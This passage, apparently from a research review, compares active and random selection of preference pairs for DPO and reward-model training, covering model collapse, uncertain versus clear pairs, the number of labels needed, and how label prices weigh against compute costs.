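Active selection protected Gemma 2B on the harmlessness task but not on instruction following. The spread between runs suggests that most of these drops come from one run in three collapsing. If so, there were about six collapses with random selection and three with active selection, too few to establish a difference. None happened with a GPT-5 judge, so using a better judge may prevent collapse more reliably than active selection does.

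Oh and colleagues tested only one acquisition rule, on two sources of data, and no model above 7 billion parameters. Their rule also favours pairs with large gaps in quality, an approach that worked in ActiveUltraFeedback. It probably failed here partly because all the answers came from the model in training, which leaves fewer large gaps to find. Melikidze and colleagues saw a related effect when they restricted their pool of 30 models to the 15 largest, which greatly reduced the gains. A pool of the five largest and five smallest stayed competitive with the full pool.

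The gap estimates were probably worse too. Oh and colleagues used the model's implicit reward, which is zero for every answer when DPO starts. Later in training, a large implicit gap means the model already strongly prefers one answer, and DPO gives the pair little weight if the label agrees with that preference.

### Uncertain pairs and clear pairs

Uncertain pairs are more useful to label for training a reward model, because it learns little from comparisons it can already predict. DPO needs a correct label and a real difference between the answers, so clear pairs suit it better.

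Close pairs need many labels before the majority's preference is clear. If 55% of people prefer one answer, a single label will be wrong 45% of the time, and it takes about 270 labels to be 95% sure of the majority's choice. If 90% prefer it, three labels are enough to be 97% sure. The InfoMax results are consistent with this difference between close and clear pairs. Its uncertain pairs produced a worse DPO model than randomly selected pairs did. They produced a slightly better reward model, but the margin was just under what Melikidze and colleagues consider significant.

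Reward models can also disagree about a pair that people find easy to judge. If one model predicts a 0.9 probability that the first answer is better and another predicts 0.1, a person may see at once which is better, and the label will be both informative and reliable. These pairs are the best ones to have labelled, and measuring disagreement between models finds them more directly than looking for average predictions near 0.5. If several people label such a pair and split evenly, more labels will not help much, and the developer can record the vote shares instead of collecting more.

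A developer can also use both kinds of pair in the same project. They can first buy labels for pairs on which the reward models disagree and use those labels to improve the reward models. They can then use the improved scores to choose clear pairs for DPO.

### Label prices and compute prices

Active selection saves money if the labels it avoids cost more than the extra computing. Let $c$ be the price of a label, $k_a$ and $k_r$ the compute cost per pair with active and random selection, and $f$ the fraction of the labels that active selection needs for the same result. Active selection is cheaper when

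$$c > \frac{f k_a - k_r}{1-f}$$

Generating 30 answers to each of the 60,000 prompts in ActiveUltraFeedback took about 600 GPU-hours, and the selection loop took 32. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, this costs 3.1 cents per pair. Random selection needs only two answers per prompt, at about 0.2 cents per pair. If active selection needs a sixth of the labels that random selection needs, it is cheaper overall once a label costs more than about 0.4 cents. If it needs 90% of them, the threshold rises to about 26 cents.

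If a human label costs $1, 10,000 actively chosen pairs would cost about $10,300 and 60,000 random ones about $60,100. With a judge model at a tenth of a cent per label, the totals would be about $320 and $180, so random selection would be cheaper even though it uses six times as many labels. These figures leave out training, which costs less with fewer pairs.

If each cycle labels 64 pairs, the extra 172 seconds that Oh and colleagues measured add about 0.2 cents per pair at the same GPU price. This is negligible for a developer paying people to label, and the main objection is that the rule brought no consistent gain. But if the developer uses a fast, cheap judge model instead, the extra time could double or triple the cost of each labelled pair.

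Waiting for human labels also slows training. Melikidze and colleagues updated their reward model after every 64 prompts, which makes about 950 rounds. At one round a day, human labelling would take more than two and a half years. A few large rounds are more practical, but the selection method must then avoid duplicates within each round, as D-optimal design does. Han and colleagues' approach needs only one round.

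A small trial can show whether a rule is worth using. A developer could buy 1,000 labels for random pairs and 1,000 for pairs chosen with the rule, train a model on each set and compare the results on new prompts. A few hundred more random pairs, kept out of training, can serve as a test set for the reward model. Pairs chosen with the rule are unsuitable for this because they are unusually hard or clear by design.
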